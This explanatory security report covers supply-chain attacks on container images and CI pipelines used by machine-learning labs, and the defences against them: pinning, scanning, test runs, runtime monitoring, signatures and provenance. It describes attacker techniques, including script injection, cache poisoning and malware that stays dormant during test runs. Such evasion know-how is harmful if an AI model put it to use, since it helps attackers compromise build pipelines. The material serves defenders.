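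### Pull requests that give strangers access to a pipeline

Some attackers get into a build pipeline without stealing a credential. In December 2024, attackers added a cryptominer to releases of Ultralytics, a popular Python package for object detection. A container image whose build installed one of those releases would have contained the miner. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook attributes the compromise to script injection in GitHub Actions, GitHub's system for running automated jobs.

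Anyone can propose a change to a public project through a pull request, and many projects automatically run a job when one arrives. If the job inserts text from the request, such as its title or branch name, directly into a shell command, the shell may run that text as a command. This is called script injection. The danger is greatest with the `pull_request_target` trigger, which can give the job access to the project's secrets. PyPI advises projects to avoid this trigger and to pass outside text to commands through environment variables, so that the shell treats it as data.

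Attackers still use this method. *What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means* (Owen, 2026) summarizes research by the security company Radware, which found at least 83 malicious posts to 61 public repositories, most of them sent within 43 minutes on 1 September 2026. Radware found evidence that the commands ran in only two cases and couldn't tell whether they had altered any code. The success rate was low, but sending automated posts takes almost no effort.

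A pull request can also tamper with files that a later job will reuse. Akamai describes another 2026 attack, in which a pull request from outside the web-software project TanStack started a job that could write to the project's build cache. The attackers put malicious code in the cache and waited for a later job to use it. Projects can prevent this by giving jobs that handle outside requests a separate cache, or no permission to write to any cache.

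### The GitHub Actions that became malicious again

Projects usually refer to Actions, which are reusable pipeline steps, by a tag, much as they do with images. On 18 May 2026, attackers moved every tag of issues-helper and maintain-one-comment, two Actions that automate routine work on bug reports and comments. Sharma (2026), in *actions-cool/issues-helper GitHub Action Compromised*, found that the attackers had created 53 malicious commits for issues-helper within 3 minutes 16 seconds and 15 for maintain-one-comment within 39 seconds. The commit messages imitated the maintainers' style, but none of the commits belonged to the projects' normal history.

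The malicious code read the memory of the GitHub process that holds a job's decrypted secrets and sent them to the attackers. GitHub disabled both repositories on 19 May. Jobs that used the Actions then failed during setup, before any malicious code could run.

On 16 September, the repositories became accessible again with the malicious tags still in place. Any project that had left the broken job in its settings since May would have started running the malicious code, even if neither the project nor the attackers did anything. *Re-Enabled GitHub Actions Expose Thousands of Repositories to Mini Shai-Hulud* (Zanki, 2026) reported the problem on 24 September. Mini Shai-Hulud is the self-spreading malware campaign linked to the attack.

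According to *Отключённые GitHub Actions ожили с вредоносными тегами и снова начали красть секреты* (Antipov, 2026), GitHub had disabled the repositories again by 25 September, and nobody has explained publicly why they reopened. About 15,000 repositories depend on issues-helper. That figure is only an upper limit on the number of victims of that Action, because nobody knows how many of those repositories referred to it by tag or ran it during those nine days.

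The danger to container images is indirect, since neither Action builds images. The malware could steal only the secrets available to the job it ran in, and a job that sorts bug reports does not need a registry password. But if a project made its secrets available to every job, as LiteLLM did, the malware could have stolen the password for its image registry. No published account describes an image poisoned through these two Actions.

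Theft from pipelines continued in the autumn. In November, *Check your GitHub repos* (Zorz, 2026) reported that another secret stealer had spread through stolen tokens and run in more than 1,800 repositories.

### Pinning everything the build uses

To pin an input is to specify one exact version of it, preferably by hash. examplelab could replace the first two lines of its build file with these:

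```
FROM examplevendor/pytorch-gpu:2.9@sha256:5b1f…c20e
COPY requirements.lock /app/requirements.lock
RUN pip install --require-hashes -r /app/requirements.lock
```

The first line now fixes the base image by digest. The last line makes the installer reject any package whose hash isn't in the lock file. In the pipeline's settings, the lab should refer to each Action by its full commit hash instead of a tag. According to Sharma, only projects that had pinned issues-helper to the full hash of a good commit escaped the May attack.

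Pinned versions have to change eventually, or the image accumulates known flaws. For routine updates, PyPI recommends a "cooldown", a setting that makes the installer ignore releases younger than a set age, such as three days. The table compares cooldowns with pinning in three of the attacks.

| Attack | What the attackers changed | A pin set before the attack | A three-day cooldown |
|---|---|---|---|
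| xz in Debian's images | The contents of new package versions | Effective | Too short, because the images predated the discovery by more than two weeks |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Two new releases | Effective | Effective, because PyPI acted within three hours |
| issues-helper | The commits behind old version tags | Effective if it named a full commit | No help, because the version numbers were already old |

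A cooldown would also have protected users of telnyx, another Python package that attackers poisoned three days after LiteLLM, because PyPI quarantined the poisoned releases after 3 hours 42 minutes. But a cooldown works only if somebody else notices the problem during the wait. If every user waited three days, detection would depend on researchers and automated scanners that examine new releases as soon as they appear.

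PyPI notes that the update tools Dependabot and Renovate skip the cooldown for security fixes by default. Someone at the lab should still check that an urgent release matches the project's public source and announcement before updating the lock file.

Pinning also doesn't cover anything the build downloads without a hash. A build command may fetch an installation script from a website, and a pinned Action may download other software when it runs. A malicious step in the same job as the build can alter the image's files after the installer has checked them. The lab should therefore run scanners and other outside tools in separate jobs that can't write to the build directory, its cache or the registry.

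## Can scanners and test runs detect a poisoned image?

Scanners can find malicious code that somebody has already reported, and a test run can reveal code that acts soon after the container starts. Neither reliably finds new code written for a particular target, and vulnerability scanners, the most common kind of scanner, don't look for it.

The table gives the expected results of four kinds of check on examplelab's image A, which the lab built at 11:10 UTC on 24 March with a malicious version of LiteLLM.

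| Check | What it examines | Result that morning | Result a week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability scanner | Package versions | No warning about the malware | A warning, if its database also lists malicious packages |
| Secret scanner | Text that resembles passwords and keys | Nothing relevant | Nothing relevant |
| Malware scanner | Files that match known malware | Probably nothing | A warning, if its vendor has added the file |
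| Isolated test run | Running programs and their connections | A suspicious connection, if the test starts Python | The same |

### What a vulnerability scanner reads

A vulnerability scanner lists the packages in an image and looks up their versions in databases of known flaws. It gets the list mainly from records that package managers leave behind, so it doesn't need to examine most of the files. If an attacker alters a PyTorch library but leaves the version number alone, the scanner reports the same flaws as before.

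Bufalino, Blaise and Secci (2025), in *ORCA*, measured what share of an image's files appears in scanners' reports. Across 600 popular images, the median for Trivy was 0.53%, because it lists only the files that index packages. The researchers' own tool reached 87.5%, but it mostly links files to packages and doesn't check them for malicious code.

In one test, deleting Debian's package records from a small web server image built on an official Python image cut Trivy's findings from 1,164 to 6, although the vulnerable software was still there. Amazon's scanner skipped the image without showing an error, so a user could easily have thought it was clean.

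Bufalino and colleagues assumed that honest developers had removed the records by accident. An attacker could remove them deliberately, but would gain little by hiding new malicious code from a tool that doesn't look for it. Removing records would be more useful for hiding a package that the databases already list as malicious.

Scanners can also miss software that a build downloads directly from a website. Such software was present in 187 of the 600 images, and none of the existing scanners detected it in the researchers' test. Trivy's *Vulnerability Scanning* says the tool can detect software installed outside a package manager only in some cases, such as Go programs that contain their own package list. Google (2025) said that accounting for every file in an image was a future goal for its scanner, OSV-Scanner.

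Some vulnerability databases now include packages reported as malicious. OpenSSF's *Detecting Malicious Packages using the OSV API* gives an example in which OSV-Scanner identifies LiteLLM as malicious under the record MAL-2026-2144. Such scans help a lab find old images that still contain known malware. They would not have stopped image A that morning, because PyPI received its first report about the package around noon. The lab should therefore save each image's package list and recheck it every day, which doesn't require downloading the image again.

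### How far the scanners agree

Vulnerability scanners often disagree even about accidental flaws. Kapelinski and colleagues ran six open-source scanners on their 52,895 Docker Hub images. Trivy, Grype and OSV-Scanner looked for vulnerabilities, while the other three listed software, checked settings or searched for secrets. None was a malware scanner, so the results don't show how many images were poisoned.

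The three vulnerability scanners reported 80.7 million distinct combinations of a flaw and a package. All three agreed on only 2.7% of them, and 66.8% were reported by only one scanner. Grype found the most but missed about a third of them.

Trivy failed on about a fifth of the images. Four in five of its error messages concerned a locked cache, a problem that arose because the researchers ran many scans in parallel. The failures also reduced the measured agreement, since three scanners can't agree about an image that one of them didn't scan. If those images contained a fifth of the flaws, agreement on the rest would be:

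2.7% ÷ 0.8 ≈ 3.4%

Some of the remaining disagreement may come from naming, because two databases can list the same flaw under different identifiers. An earlier study of 44 images found overlaps of 0.59 to 0.80 between pairs of scanners, where 1 means identical results. The totals from Kapelinski and colleagues imply an overlap of only about 0.28 to 0.41 for Grype and Trivy, the closest pair in their study. The 2.7% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often scanners truly disagree about a flaw.

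The researchers recommend using at least two vulnerability scanners with different databases. This is good advice for finding accidental flaws, but a second scanner adds little protection against new malicious code. It is also one more program that attackers could poison, as they did with Trivy.

### Searching for secrets

A secret scanner can warn a publisher about a leaked password before an attacker uses it to overwrite the publisher's images. It doesn't look for malicious code, and most of its warnings are false alarms. TruffleHog, the secret scanner in the same study, flagged 76.9% of the images. The researchers checked 1,100 randomly chosen findings by hand, and only three looked like real credentials. The other 99.7% were most often package checksums and operating-system data.

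Applying that rate to all 4.92 million findings gives:

3 ÷ 1,100 × 4,920,000 ≈ 13,400 possible credentials

With only three examples in the sample, the real number could plausibly be from about 5,000 to 39,000. That is enough to make secret scanning worthwhile, but a lab should check whether a finding is a real credential before blocking an image.

### Matching known malware

Malware scanners compare an image's files with known malicious ones. Prisma Cloud's *Malware scanning* describes a scanner that looks up the hashes of compiled programs in every layer, including those from the base image. Hash matches cause few false alarms, but an attacker can avoid them by changing a single byte. A check limited to compiled programs would also miss the malicious start-up file in LiteLLM, which was Python text.

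According to Anchore's *Malware Scanning*, the company's product uses ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program that can also recognize patterns within files. The product updates its malware database before analysing each image, but scans the files only during that analysis. If researchers first identify a piece of malware a day later, the lab has to analyse the image again to find it.

Sysdig gives its customers a list of digests of malicious images, and Chierici suggests using it to block those images before they start. This stops exact copies, but an attacker who rebuilds the image gets a new digest that isn't on the list.

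Labs can't rely on the registry to catch every poisoned image either. CNCF's *Researchers at Sysdig find over 1650 malicious containers in public Docker Hub* notes that Docker Hub is too large for its operators to examine every upload daily. Morag found that mining campaigns there can last for years.

### A classifier trained on whole file systems

In *Malware Detection in Docker Containers*, Nousias, Katsaros and colleagues (2025) trained image-recognition models to spot compromised containers without a list of known malware. They built small Ubuntu containers, ran malware in some, then deleted the malware itself, leaving only its changes to other files. Their dataset, COSOCO, has 3,364 containers, of which 1,139 are compromised.

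The researchers turned each container's files into a picture, with roughly one pixel per byte. They shrank the pictures, cut them into squares and trained the models to recognize squares that contained changes made by malware. They flagged the whole container if any square looked suspicious.

The models were tested on 229 compromised and 447 clean containers and compared with VirusTotal, a service that runs more than 70 antivirus programs. The false alarm figures below are calculated from the published scores.

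| Method | Compromised containers found | Clean containers flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, the best model | 66% | About 32 of 447 | 84% |
| At least one VirusTotal program | 55% | About 1 of 447 | 85% |
| Calling every container clean | 0% | 0 of 447 | 66% |

Nousias and colleagues base their conclusion that their model beats VirusTotal on its higher F1 score, which combines the share of malware found with the share of alarms that are correct. But a third of the test containers were compromised, a far larger share than on Docker Hub, and the model's extra false alarms matter much more when malicious images are rare.

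The artificial compromises are more like a container that an intruder broke into and then cleaned up than an image that someone poisoned during its build. Deleting the malware made the test harder than many real cases, since a poisoned image usually still contains the malicious code. In early experiments that left the malware in place, detection was nearly perfect.

In other ways the test was easier than checking a machine-learning image. All the malware came from a public collection, and more than two-thirds of the compromised containers held Mirai or Gafgyt, two families best known for attacking routers and cameras. The test samples didn't appear in the training data, but they mostly belonged to the same families, and the test included no altered Python packages.

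The containers were also under 200 MB. After shrinking, each pixel represented about 38 bytes. Shrinking Rancher's 5.7 GB vLLM image to the same number of pixels would make each pixel represent about 1,360 bytes. One malware family in the dataset changed only 512 bytes on average, so its traces could disappear within a single pixel.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a detector catches 99% of malicious images and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. If a share p of all images is malicious, then:

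share of alarms that are correct = 0.99p ÷ (0.99p + 0.01(1 − p))

The table applies this to 100,000 images, using three rates from the Docker Hub surveys.

| Share of images that are malicious | Malicious images caught | Clean images flagged | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.66% (Sysdig) | 653 | 993 | 40% |
| 0.084% (17 of 20,147 images checked by Liu, Ji and colleagues) | 83 | 999 | 8% |
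| 0.002% (the same study's 42 finds among 2.2 million images) | 2 | 1,000 | 0.2% |

The last row uses the uncorrected rate, which is too low, but it shows how strongly rarity affects the result. Sysdig's rate is probably too high. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Find 1600+ Malicious Docker Hub Images*, 17% of the images Sysdig counted as malicious were in the embedded secrets category. Leaving those out reduces the share of correct alarms from 40% to about 35%.

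The COSOCO model would do much worse than this hypothetical detector. At Sysdig's rate of 0.66% malicious images, only about 6% of the model's alarms would be correct, compared with about 62% of VirusTotal's. The VirusTotal figure is very uncertain because it rests on a single false alarm. A clean result from the model isn't very reassuring either, since it lowers the chance that an image is malicious only to 0.24%.

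A detector that raises too many false alarms for a large registry can still be useful to a lab. If examplelab checks 20 new images a week, a 1% false-alarm rate means one unnecessary investigation every five weeks. At the same rate, a registry that checked one image from each of Docker Hub's 12.7 million repositories would get about 127,000 false alarms.

A second check helps greatly if its errors are independent of the first check's errors. At a rate of 0.084%, if two independent detectors of this quality both flagged an image, they would be right about 89% of the time. Two malware scanners that use the same database aren't independent, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Docker's reviewers had better evidence in the KICS case, because the three mismatches they found came from different sources.

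### Test runs and code that waits

A test run starts the image on an isolated machine and records which programs it launches, which files it opens and where it connects. This can reveal malware that isn't in the stored image. Prevasio gives the example of an image that downloads a cryptocurrency miner's source code, compiles it and runs it. A scanner that only reads the stored image can't find the compiled miner.

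Running images takes far more computing time than looking up package versions. Prevasio used 800 machines for a month to process about 3.56 million images, or roughly ten minutes of machine time per image.

Even benign images may do little in a test run. In *Uncontained Danger*, Tsoukaladelis, Perdisci and Nikiforakis (2025) ran 173,683 Docker Hub images and recorded their network traffic for two minutes each. About 13% contacted the internet. They then used a language model to write start commands for 41,968 images from the images' documentation. With those commands, 1,948 images looked up public internet addresses, including 572 that hadn't done so with the default settings. But the new commands also stopped some images from working, so the researchers recommend trying both the default settings and the generated commands.

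An attacker can write malicious code that stays inactive during a test run. If examplelab tests an image for ten minutes on a machine without a GPU, code that runs only when it finds a GPU will do nothing. The check wouldn't look suspicious, because PyTorch programs routinely check for a GPU. Code set to start on a certain date will do nothing in test runs before then. To target only real training jobs, an attacker can make the code wait until it finds a Kubernetes token or hundreds of workers, neither of which a small test machine normally has.

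The lab can make the test more realistic by using a GPU node, the job's real start command and a clock set to a later date. At a hypothetical price of $2.50 per GPU-hour, one eight-GPU node costs $20 an hour and all 64 cost $1,280. A short test wouldn't expose code that waits until the second week of training, even on the full cluster.

Decoy credentials, such as a fake cloud password, are easy to add to a test run. A legitimate training program has no reason to use them, so any attempt to log in with one is strong evidence of theft. The lab should keep watching the decoys after the test ends, because thieves may not use stolen credentials for weeks.

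A clean test result can also become outdated even if the image doesn't change. Tsoukaladelis and colleagues found 82 images that tried to contact internet domains anyone could register. They registered four such domains, and over two months 311 machines that appeared to be running the affected images connected to them. An attacker who owned those domains might have been able to send malicious updates. Regular retesting helps, but an outside server can change its response between tests.

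### Monitoring containers in production

In a real job, the GPUs, credentials and other workers are present, so code that runs only when it detects them may activate. Monitoring can then catch it, though possibly after it has done some damage.

Falco, an open-source monitoring tool, watches containers' system calls from the host. According to *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026), Falco has about 100 default rules, including ones for unexpected shells, access to sensitive files and outbound connections. *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (2026) describes two of these rules. One raises an alarm when an unapproved program reads credentials such as remote-login keys or Kubernetes secrets. The other detects changes to directories that hold programs.

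The first rule is suited to detecting the credential theft in the Trivy and LiteLLM attacks. However, a process can read its own environment variables from memory without opening a file, so the rule won't detect malicious code that takes passwords from those variables. The second rule is less useful against a poisoned image because the altered programs are already in place when the container starts.

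Falco also checks each event separately and raises an alarm only after the kernel has carried out the request, so it might report a stolen key after the program has read it. The researchers' own tool, BPFence, can apply the same rules earlier and block the request before the kernel completes it. It can also connect related events, such as reading a key and then opening a network connection.

*eBPF-PATROL* (2025) describes another prototype, which blocked every attack its developers tried, but they tried only a few obvious ones. Its one false alarm came from a diagnostic script that used ptrace, a system call for inspecting another process. Debuggers use the same call, so a similar rule could raise an alarm when an engineer attaches one to a stuck training job.

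Outbound traffic is easier to judge, because a training job needs to contact few addresses. examplelab could allow connections only to its data storage, its model server and the other nodes, and investigate any attempt to connect elsewhere. This would have exposed the connections that the malicious Trivy, KICS and LiteLLM releases made to lookalike addresses.

Allowing popular websites weakens this protection. In the default runs by Tsoukaladelis and colleagues, 19% of the images that looked up public addresses contacted npm, a JavaScript package index, and 6% contacted GitHub. If examplelab allows GitHub, malware can send stolen data there, as the Trivy malware tried to do. The lab can avoid this by downloading its code and packages beforehand and blocking GitHub during training.

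Traffic monitoring also can't detect code that only changes the weights, because the altered checkpoint has the usual size and goes to the usual storage server.

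## What do digests, signatures and provenance records protect against?

Digests, signatures and provenance records help a lab confirm that it is running the image it chose, that the expected publisher approved it, and that a known build system made it from known source code. Unlike a scanner, which looks for signs of harm in an image's files or behaviour, these checks do not examine what the code does, so a malicious image can pass all of them.

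### Pulling an image by digest

When a node downloads an image by digest, the container runtime hashes the manifest it receives and compares the result with the digest in the job file. It then checks the configuration and layers against the manifest, as it does for any download, and rejects the image if any hash differs. An attacker who controls the registry can therefore refuse to deliver the right image but can't substitute another. However, as Docker points out, a digest doesn't prove who published the image.

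### Checking a signature

The two main signing tools are Cosign, from the Sigstore project, and Notation, from the Notary Project. Both store signatures in the registry next to the image. The publisher signs a short statement that contains the image's digest. The verifier then accepts the image if two conditions hold:

Verify(K, m, s) = true, and the digest in m = the digest of the image

K is the publisher's public key, m is the signed statement, and s is the signature. The first condition shows that the holder of the matching private key signed the statement, and the second shows that the statement refers to this image.

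The lab has to get the public key from a source the attacker can't change. LiteLLM's *Docker Image Security Guide* therefore links to the key in a fixed commit of the project's source code.

Cosign can also sign images without a permanent key. The publisher proves its identity to a provider such as GitHub or Google, and Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate that ties a temporary key to that identity. A public log records the signature. According to Sigstore's *Verifying Signatures*, the verifier specifies both the expected identity and the provider that vouched for it. Accepting any valid certificate would be useless, since anyone with a free account can get one. LiteLLM advises users to specify the exact identity of its release workflow, so that a signature from another workflow or branch fails verification.

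Notation uses conventional certificates, and the lab decides which certificate authorities and publishers to trust.

A Cosign signature normally covers the digest but not the tag. An attacker who can move tags could point the tag "2.4" at an older image that the publisher signed but that has a known flaw. The signature check would pass, but pinning the image by digest would prevent the swap.

### Checking a provenance record

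Many provenance records follow SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework for describing how software was built. The record lists the image's digest, source repository and build system, and usually the exact commit. The verifier checks the record's signature, matches the digest to the image, and compares the source and build system with the expected ones.

The last comparison is essential because the malicious KICS image had a provenance record, but the record named the wrong repository. A lab that only checked whether a record existed would have accepted the image.

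At SLSA's build level 3, the build system must keep the key that signs the provenance record out of reach of the build's own steps, so a malicious package that runs during the build can't forge the record. However, the record will accurately describe a build that included the malicious package.

Genuine images sometimes lack these records. Grafana Labs' *Verify signed container images* explains that the company signs images of its Tempo software after publishing them, and a signing failure doesn't block the release. A cluster that requires signatures would reject the unsigned image, and a hurried operator might then turn off the check.

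### Rebuilding an image for comparison

In a reproducible build, two people who start from the same source code, base image and packages get identical files. If a second builder on a separate machine gets the same digest, the first build system almost certainly added nothing of its own. This is the strongest check against a compromised build machine, but it also takes the most work, because even differences in timestamps or file order can change the digest.

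The builder of a GPU image copies NVIDIA's closed-source libraries instead of compiling them, so for those libraries, a match between two builds shows only that both used the same copies.

The second builder also shouldn't share a cache with the first. vLLM, for example, reuses compiled code from shared storage that only the builders for its main branch can change (Luu, 2026, *Keeping vLLM Production Quality*). That restriction is sensible, but if malicious code got into the cache, a rebuild using the same cache would reproduce it.

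### Stopping an image with admission control

Admission control makes these checks compulsory. When someone submits a job, Kubernetes sends its details to a program that looks up the image's digest, fetches the signature and checks it against the cluster's rules. The program should also replace the image tag in the job with the digest it checked, because otherwise an attacker could point the tag at a different image between the check and the download. Docker recommends Kyverno for Cosign signatures and Ratify with Gatekeeper for Notation signatures.

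Signature rules can leave some images unchecked. LiteLLM publishes an example rule for the Sigstore Policy Controller, which checks images only in the parts of a cluster that operators have labelled. The rule covers image names on GitHub's registry but not the same images on LiteLLM's own mirror. Operators also have to decide whether the cluster accepts images that no rule covers. If it does, a lookalike image from another account gets in without a signature.

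When a rule lists several keys, a signature from any one of them is enough. Operators therefore have to delete old keys from the list, or a thief who has one can keep using it.

According to LiteLLM, Google's Binary Authorization can't verify the project's keyless signatures, and Amazon's cloud doesn't natively check Cosign signatures at deployment. A lab can verify signatures in its deployment pipeline instead, but anyone who can start containers directly can bypass that check.

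### How the checks perform against six attacks

Suppose examplelab runs a finished image from examplevendor. The lab knows the vendor's signing identity and source repository, and its admission rule requires the vendor's signature. It also recorded the image's digest before the attack, except in the lookalike case. The table shows whether each check would stop the malicious image.

| Attack | Digest pin | Signature | Provenance record | Independent rebuild | Admission rule |
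|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookalike image | No, if the lab copied the lookalike's digest | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it uses the real source | Yes, if the cluster rejects images no rule covers |
| Overwritten tag | Yes | Yes, except for older signed images | Yes, except for older genuine images | Yes | Yes, except for older signed images |
| Stolen signing identity | Until the next update | No | Yes, if the thief can't forge the record too | Yes | No |
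| Poisoned base | Until the next update | No | No, but it may help trace affected images | No, if it uses the same base | No |
| Poisoned package | Until the next update | No | No, but it may help trace affected images | No, if it installs the same package | No |
| Compromised pipeline | Until the next update | No | No, if the attacker uses the normal build | Only if the malicious code isn't in the source | No |

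A digest pin protects the lab well by keeping it on an image from before the attack. At the next update, the lab has to choose a new digest and then depends on the other checks.

Signatures offer little protection in the last three rows because the real publisher unknowingly signs the malicious image. The publisher is better placed than its customers to prevent this, by pinning what goes into the build, as LiteLLM did with the packages in its official image before the March attack.

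### A valid signature on a malicious release

After the March attack, LiteLLM isolated the stages of its pipeline, locked its release tags on Docker Hub and began signing its images with Cosign, according to Dholakia's *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM*.

These measures didn't stop the October attack. Wang explains that the intruders stole three GitHub tokens. Arghire (2026), in *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack*, reports that they used stolen tokens to push and approve the malicious release. LiteLLM's official pipeline then built and signed it, according to Cornelißen and a post on a Korean PyTorch forum, *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026). Locked tags didn't help either, because the malicious release had a new version number.

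Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, cites an estimate by Wiz that users downloaded the malicious Python package about 49,000 times in the roughly two hours it was available. A lab that installed every correctly signed release immediately would have had no protection, and waiting a few days before updating would have worked better than checking the signature.

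LiteLLM replaced its signing key on 23 October. It tells users to trust the old key only for images published before the malicious release. Since 15 November it has signed releases without a permanent key, so an intruder can no longer copy one and use it later. Keyless signing probably wouldn't have stopped the October attack, because the certificate identifies the release workflow and the attackers used that workflow to make the release. But keyless signing also gives LiteLLM a public list of signatures made in its name, which would help it notice any that don't match a planned release.

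### gh0stEdit: a signature that nobody compared with the image

In *gh0stEdit*, Mills, White and Legg (2025) altered container images without changing the build history that Docker displays. In one test, they signed an Alpine-based image with Docker Content Trust, Docker's older signing system. They then replaced BusyBox, a set of basic system programs, with an older, vulnerable version, and Docker still reported the signature as it had before.

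The cryptography still worked. The altered image had a new digest that no longer matched the signed one, but Docker never compared the two. A user could have found the mismatch only by looking up both digests and comparing them by hand.

To use this weakness, an attacker must already be able to change images on a developer's machine, in a build pipeline or in a trusted repository. Mills and colleagues acknowledge that this access is the main obstacle. Their signature test used a copy on the local machine. They don't report replacing the signed image in the registry and pulling it with Content Trust turned on, so the test doesn't support their broader conclusion that such an image would pass all the recommended safeguards. A node that pulled the image by its original digest would have rejected the altered version.

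The researchers also tried seven inspection and scanning tools on an official Python image in which they had replaced the Python program with one that reported its use to an outside server. Of the six tools that read stored files, only one flagged the new program, and it rated the severity as low. The seventh, NeuVector, watches running containers and raised an alert about the network traffic in its monitoring mode, but not in its default learning mode. The researchers could hide the traffic only by running the container in privileged mode with access to the host's processes, which a well-run cluster would not allow.

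They reported the problem to Docker in August 2024 and proposed that Docker compare the signed digest with the image's actual digest, which would fix the flaw. They also suggested recording when someone last edited an image, but an attacker who can rewrite an image's other records could probably fake that date.

Newer tools can leave a similar gap if people use them carelessly. Cosign normally checks the copy of an image in the registry. If users of Docker's own verification tool also have a local copy, Docker tells them to add a prefix to the image's name so that the tool looks in the registry. A successful check therefore doesn't prove that the local copy is intact. A lab should verify a digest and then pull that same digest. If its cluster has no internet access and staff bring in images on disks, they should compare the hashes again after loading the images.

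### DockerGym: the same digest with different behaviour

A digest fixes the files in an image but not what the software downloads later. Tsoukaladelis and colleagues used the DockerGym system in their two-minute test runs to measure how often images depend on outside servers. In the default runs, 23,189 of the 173,683 images (13.4%) sent traffic to the internet and 10,188 (5.9%) looked up a public domain name.

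Tsoukaladelis and colleagues give the example of a program that checks a website for updates each time it starts. Whoever controls the website can change what the program does without changing the program's file. A serving engine that downloads a model at start-up has the same weakness.

The 13% figure doesn't mean that 13% of images download code. Some of the traffic consisted of requests for settings or for information such as event schedules. A narrower count comes from the unencrypted web traffic, which the researchers could read. In it, 90 images requested files in one compressed format and 53 in another, and the vast majority of these files contained programs. If no image requested both formats, the share is:

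(90 + 53) ÷ 173,683 ≈ 0.08%

Anyone who can intercept such a connection can replace the program before it reaches the container. The true share of images that download code is certainly higher, because this count excludes encrypted downloads and anything that happened after the first two minutes. The sample also covered Docker Hub in general, so the rate for GPU images could be quite different.

Some images contacted unregistered domains, which were either expired names or placeholders that a publisher had expected users to replace. Checking an image's digest or signature again does not protect against an attacker who registers one of these domains.

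### Which publishers sign their images

NVIDIA has signed all of its own images in its NGC catalogue since July 2023, according to the *NGC Catalog User Guide*. Users can check the signatures with Cosign and NVIDIA's public key, but for current versions of Cosign, the guide tells them to skip the check against the public log. The signature still proves that someone with NVIDIA's key signed the image. But if someone stole the key, users would have no independent record of which signatures came before the theft.

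A container image's signature doesn't cover models that the container downloads separately. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* describes a second check for the models used by its ready-made serving containers. NVIDIA has started to sign the models in its catalogue but hasn't finished.

It's less clear whether vLLM signs its official images, which users pull more than 2.5 million times a month. Luu describes in detail how the project tests and publishes 11 images per release but doesn't mention signing. The images may still be signed, so a lab should look for a signature before it writes a rule that requires one. Among other companies' builds of vLLM, Rancher labels its image as signed, and Chainguard supplies provenance for its own. LiteLLM has signed the images it publishes on GitHub's registry since version 1.83.0.

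Docker Content Trust is no longer a realistic option. Docker scheduled the service's complete shutdown for 8 December 2026. Fewer than 0.05% of Docker Hub pulls relied on it, and nobody maintains the underlying code any more. Microsoft will remove the feature from its Azure registry on 31 March 2028.

A lab that still has Content Trust turned on can turn it off to keep its pulls working, but it then loses the signature check. Docker can't create replacement signatures for other publishers, so those publishers have to adopt Cosign or Notation themselves. If examplelab depends on a publisher that hasn't, it can test the image, copy it to its own registry and sign the copy with its own key. That signature would show that the lab approved the image, not that the original publisher did.

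### Docker's case for hardened images

Docker recommends its own Docker Hardened Images in place of images that people used to check with Content Trust. It builds these images from source, leaves out unneeded software, and includes signatures and provenance records. Docker argues that an attack like the one on KICS would be "structurally much harder" against them, because no outside publisher has a password that an attacker could use to upload a replacement.

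Docker has an interest in this conclusion because it offers the images, although the basic catalogue is free. The argument is still sound for attacks that use a stolen publisher credential, such as the KICS attack and the second wave against Trivy.

As with Chainguard's rebuilt Python libraries, the protection is weaker if the attacker changes the source code. The xz backdoor was only partly in the public repository. The part that activated it was in the released source archive, so a builder who used the archive would have included it, but one who started from the repository would not.

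Hardened images also make Docker's build system a more valuable target, and Docker says every registry, including its own, is at risk. A hardened base image could reduce the number of publishers examplelab has to trust for the operating system, but not for the GPU libraries or PyTorch.

### Keeping pinned images up to date

A pinned image receives no security fixes until someone changes the digest. vLLM has released a new version about every two weeks since November 2025, so a lab that leaves its pin alone for 90 days falls about six releases behind:

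90 days ÷ 14 days per release ≈ 6.4 releases

A valid signature doesn't show that an image is up to date. Rancher's vLLM 0.13.0 image has a "Signed" label even though it contains a critical flaw.

Updating on the day of release also has a drawback. vLLM published version 0.20.0 in May 2026 and needed two emergency patches within days, according to Luu. One fixed a model that failed on certain multi-GPU systems, and the other restored lost speed. Both problems were accidental, but a lab that had updated immediately would have had to update again.

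Labs can automate much of the work of updating pinned digests. A program can watch for new releases and propose the new digest for an engineer to review. LiteLLM recommends verifying the new image, testing it outside production, changing the pin, and only then deploying it. NVIDIA provides vulnerability scan results for individual digests and rescans its public images every 30 days, so a lab can find out about vulnerabilities in an image it has pinned.

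The lab should also keep its own copy of each pinned image. Some registries delete images that no longer have a tag, and a replacement node added during a training run could not then download the image.

Training and serving images don't need the same update schedule. examplelab's training containers don't accept requests from the public, so fixes for many accidental flaws can wait until a 21-day run ends. A serving engine processes input from strangers all day, so a serious flaw in it may justify changing the pin within hours.
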